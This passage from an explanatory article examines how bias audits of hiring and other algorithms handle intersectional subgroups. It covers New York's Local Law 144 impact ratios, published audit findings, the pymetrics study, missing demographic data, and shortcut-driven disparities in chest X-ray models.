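Only the last group has a ratio below 0.8. These women are 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could leave their ratio out. That is statistically defensible, because one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But one fewer selection among the 226 black men would have lowered their ratio to 0.797, so a single selection can move a larger group across the four-fifths line too.

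A minimum group size set as a share of the data, such as the 2% limit, works badly for some datasets. The rule's other example has 168 applicants, so 2% is just over three people and every category is large enough to include. Ten of the 14 combinations have a ratio below 0.8, and one of the two groups tied for the highest rate consists of four men.

### What the published audits contain

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the others weren't necessarily breaking it.

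Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an audit limited to sex would have found none of them.

However, the 53% can include unbiased tools, because the rule doesn't require a significance test and compares every group with the one that has the highest rate. A tool that gave everyone a 50% chance of selection would usually produce at least one crossed ratio below 0.8 with the group sizes in the city's first example.

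The audits were also less comparable than a fixed list should have made them. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which the official definition rules out, generally because auditors had different interpretations of which groups could serve as the reference. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier reports, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether a tool had changed.

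Audits often omitted the ratios for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants and for Native American and Alaska Native applicants under the 2% provision. A size limit on a fixed list can therefore leave the same groups unexamined in audit after audit.

Naming the right groups doesn't make an audit useful if its data are meaningless. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from actual hiring, and at least one auditor produced fake scores with a random-number function.

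The state comptroller has since examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a note to employers, the law firm DLA Piper says the findings suggest that the city's earlier reviews were not robust. DCI Consulting, which conducts the bias audits the law requires, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations.

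### Racial gaps that disappear in the total

Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company whose models recommended or rejected applicants based on how they played online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Across all positions, the selection rate was 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. The company's own researchers had also found no worrying differences in their overall figures.

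American employment rules assess each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same for positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant:

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact after Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
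| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

After the correction, 26% of applications from black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants still went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Grouping the positions by type of occupation again hid nearly all of this adverse impact.

The racial disparities in different positions cancel out in the average, much as they do in fairness gerrymandering, with position as the second attribute. The researchers didn't need a program to find this split, because employment law already specified the racial groups and the unit of analysis. This is good evidence that a planned audit can uncover hidden disparities if it separates the right situations.

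New York's rule doesn't require that separation. Its first example pools applicants from several employers, but Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately. An employer that relies on a pooled audit could be taking a risk. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says the hiring firm is legally exposed, not the vendor.

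### Can statistics show which groups matter?

A program that crosses features treats every combination alike, whether or not the people in it share a history of discrimination. Black women do, but people who are aged 30 to 59, part-time and paid monthly may have only those features in common. If both groups have a disparity of 5 points, an auditor can't tell from the numbers which is the greater injustice.

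*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* cites critics of intersectional fairness metrics, including the philosopher Youjin Kong, who asked in a 2022 paper whether "intersectionally fair" systems are really fair to women of colour. *The Intersectionality Problem* makes a narrower moral argument, based on a principle it calls "minimal justice", that an audit shouldn't apply a lower standard to some groups than to others, whichever groups it covers.

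The paper's examples show why auditors need to know something about the society they are studying. They include discrimination against Hungarian Roma in housing, French people of North African descent in employment, and people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. The 9 ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities that the paper uses to count subgroups give 108 combinations, and only outside knowledge explains why particular ones matter in particular settings.

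Defenders of automatic discovery can reply that the program only proposes subgroups and people judge them. This seems right, as long as the judges write down their criteria before they see the results. Otherwise they could report selectively by dismissing inconvenient subgroups as meaningless. The criteria could include past exclusion, the seriousness of the harm, and whether members could easily leave the group. Members of a subgroup can also suffer from bad decisions even if the subgroup has no name or history.

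The objection also applies to official categories. "Asian" covers people from dozens of countries, and its boundaries are partly an administrative choice. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study of clinical risk models in which performance often varied more within four common ethnic groups than between them.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

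Missing data harm an audit of crossed groups more than one that uses a single attribute, because an applicant can be placed in a crossed group only if every attribute is recorded. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for 60% of applicants and sex for 52%. At most 40% can have had both recorded, or about 19% if the two gaps were unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, partly because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test.

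Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the New York audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they calculated limits for each group's selection rate. If x applicants have an unknown group, the limits are

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + x)

highest rate = (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

These bounds assume that every unknown applicant belongs to the group in question and that the tool either rejected or selected all of them. The city's first example has 250 unknown applicants. With the reference rate held fixed, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17 for women and from 0.05 to 1.84 for the 17 Native American and Alaska Native women. The ratio for women stays above 0.8 even in the worst case, but the range for the small crossed group is too wide to be of much use.

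In the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The share was 28% when the researchers assumed that applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the others. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish such limits, along with separate results for people whose group is unknown.

Searching over features such as working hours partly avoids the problem, because employers usually record them for everyone. The search could find a badly treated subgroup but couldn't show whether most of its members were of one race.

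Like a size limit, the weighted disparity can reward companies for recording few members of a minority, as *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* argues. If a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for one group, the weighted disparity is 0.7 points when the group makes up 1% of the data and 14 points when it makes up 20%. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings may discourage companies from collecting and sharing demographic data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

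### Finding a disparity is different from correcting it

Even when an audit finds a real disparity between two groups, those groups may be the wrong ones to use when retraining the model. Alloula and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that diagnosed one sex more accurately. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data didn't help. Later research found that chest drains and heart-monitor wires appeared in different proportions of men's and women's images, and that the model used them as shortcuts for predicting disease. When researchers balanced the test images by these objects, the gap between the sexes disappeared.

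Alloula and colleagues recreated the pattern with handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photos and online comments. In the X-rays, the shortcut was a pacemaker. Its presence or absence matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other, but was unrelated to the diagnosis in the test images. The researchers then applied four correction methods with many groupings.

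Correcting on the groups that showed the disparity, such as the sexes in the X-ray data, made overall performance worse than no correction in 10 of 16 experiments. The table shows what happened to the disparity itself, averaged over two of the methods:

| Groups used in the correction | Accuracy for the worse-off group | Gap between the groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5% | 6.4 |
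| The groups that showed the disparity | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Shortcut crossed with correct answer | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Shortcut, correct answer and original groups crossed | 79.2% | 2.0 |

The drop from 70.5% to 69.4% is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence of harm. But correcting on the groups that showed the disparity worked no better than correcting on random groups, while correcting on groupings that included the shortcut clearly helped.

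In the X-ray example, the training data already had equal numbers of men and women, so balancing by sex again left the pacemaker shortcut working in 87.5% of images. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis reduced this to 50%, so the pacemaker no longer helped to predict disease.

Sex was still the right grouping for measuring who was worse off, and Alloula and colleagues don't recommend replacing it for that purpose. Their experiments covered only one kind of bias, and they knew its cause because they had introduced it themselves. Developers rarely know the cause of a bias beforehand, but crossing sex with other recorded features could sometimes help them find it.

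### Auditing a fixed list before searching

An auditor can combine the two approaches. Bommasani and colleagues began with racial totals and then broke them down by position. Němeček and colleagues let a program search freely, but only among combinations of protected attributes that people have listed. They accept that some subgroups will be too small to assess, but see value in checking the rest. Limiting the search to protected attributes keeps the results close to the concerns of the law, but it would miss the disparity in the loan audit, where contract type is not a protected attribute.

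A fuller design combines the confirmatory and exploratory audits described earlier. The auditor fixes the named groups and all the settings in advance, then reports every named group in one table and the search findings in a second table labelled exploratory.

An auditor who tests both lists on the same data can divide the tolerance for false alarms unequally. Suppose there are 5 named groups and 1,000 discovered subgroups, and the total chance of a false alarm must be at most 5%. If every group gets an equal share of that 5%, the audit has an 18% chance of detecting the 4-point disparity in the earlier example, whichever list the affected group is on. Reserving 4 of the 5 percentage points for the named groups raises that chance to 61% for a named group and lowers it to 11% for a discovered subgroup. The total stays within 5% because the Bonferroni correction also allows unequal shares.

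In the loan audit, the first table would show no gap between women and men, and the second the 14% error rate for women on temporary contracts. A single list sorted by disparity would put the results for the two sexes at the bottom, where a regulator could easily miss them. If the 14% rate held in the next quarter's loans, the auditor could add that group to the fixed list for the following year.
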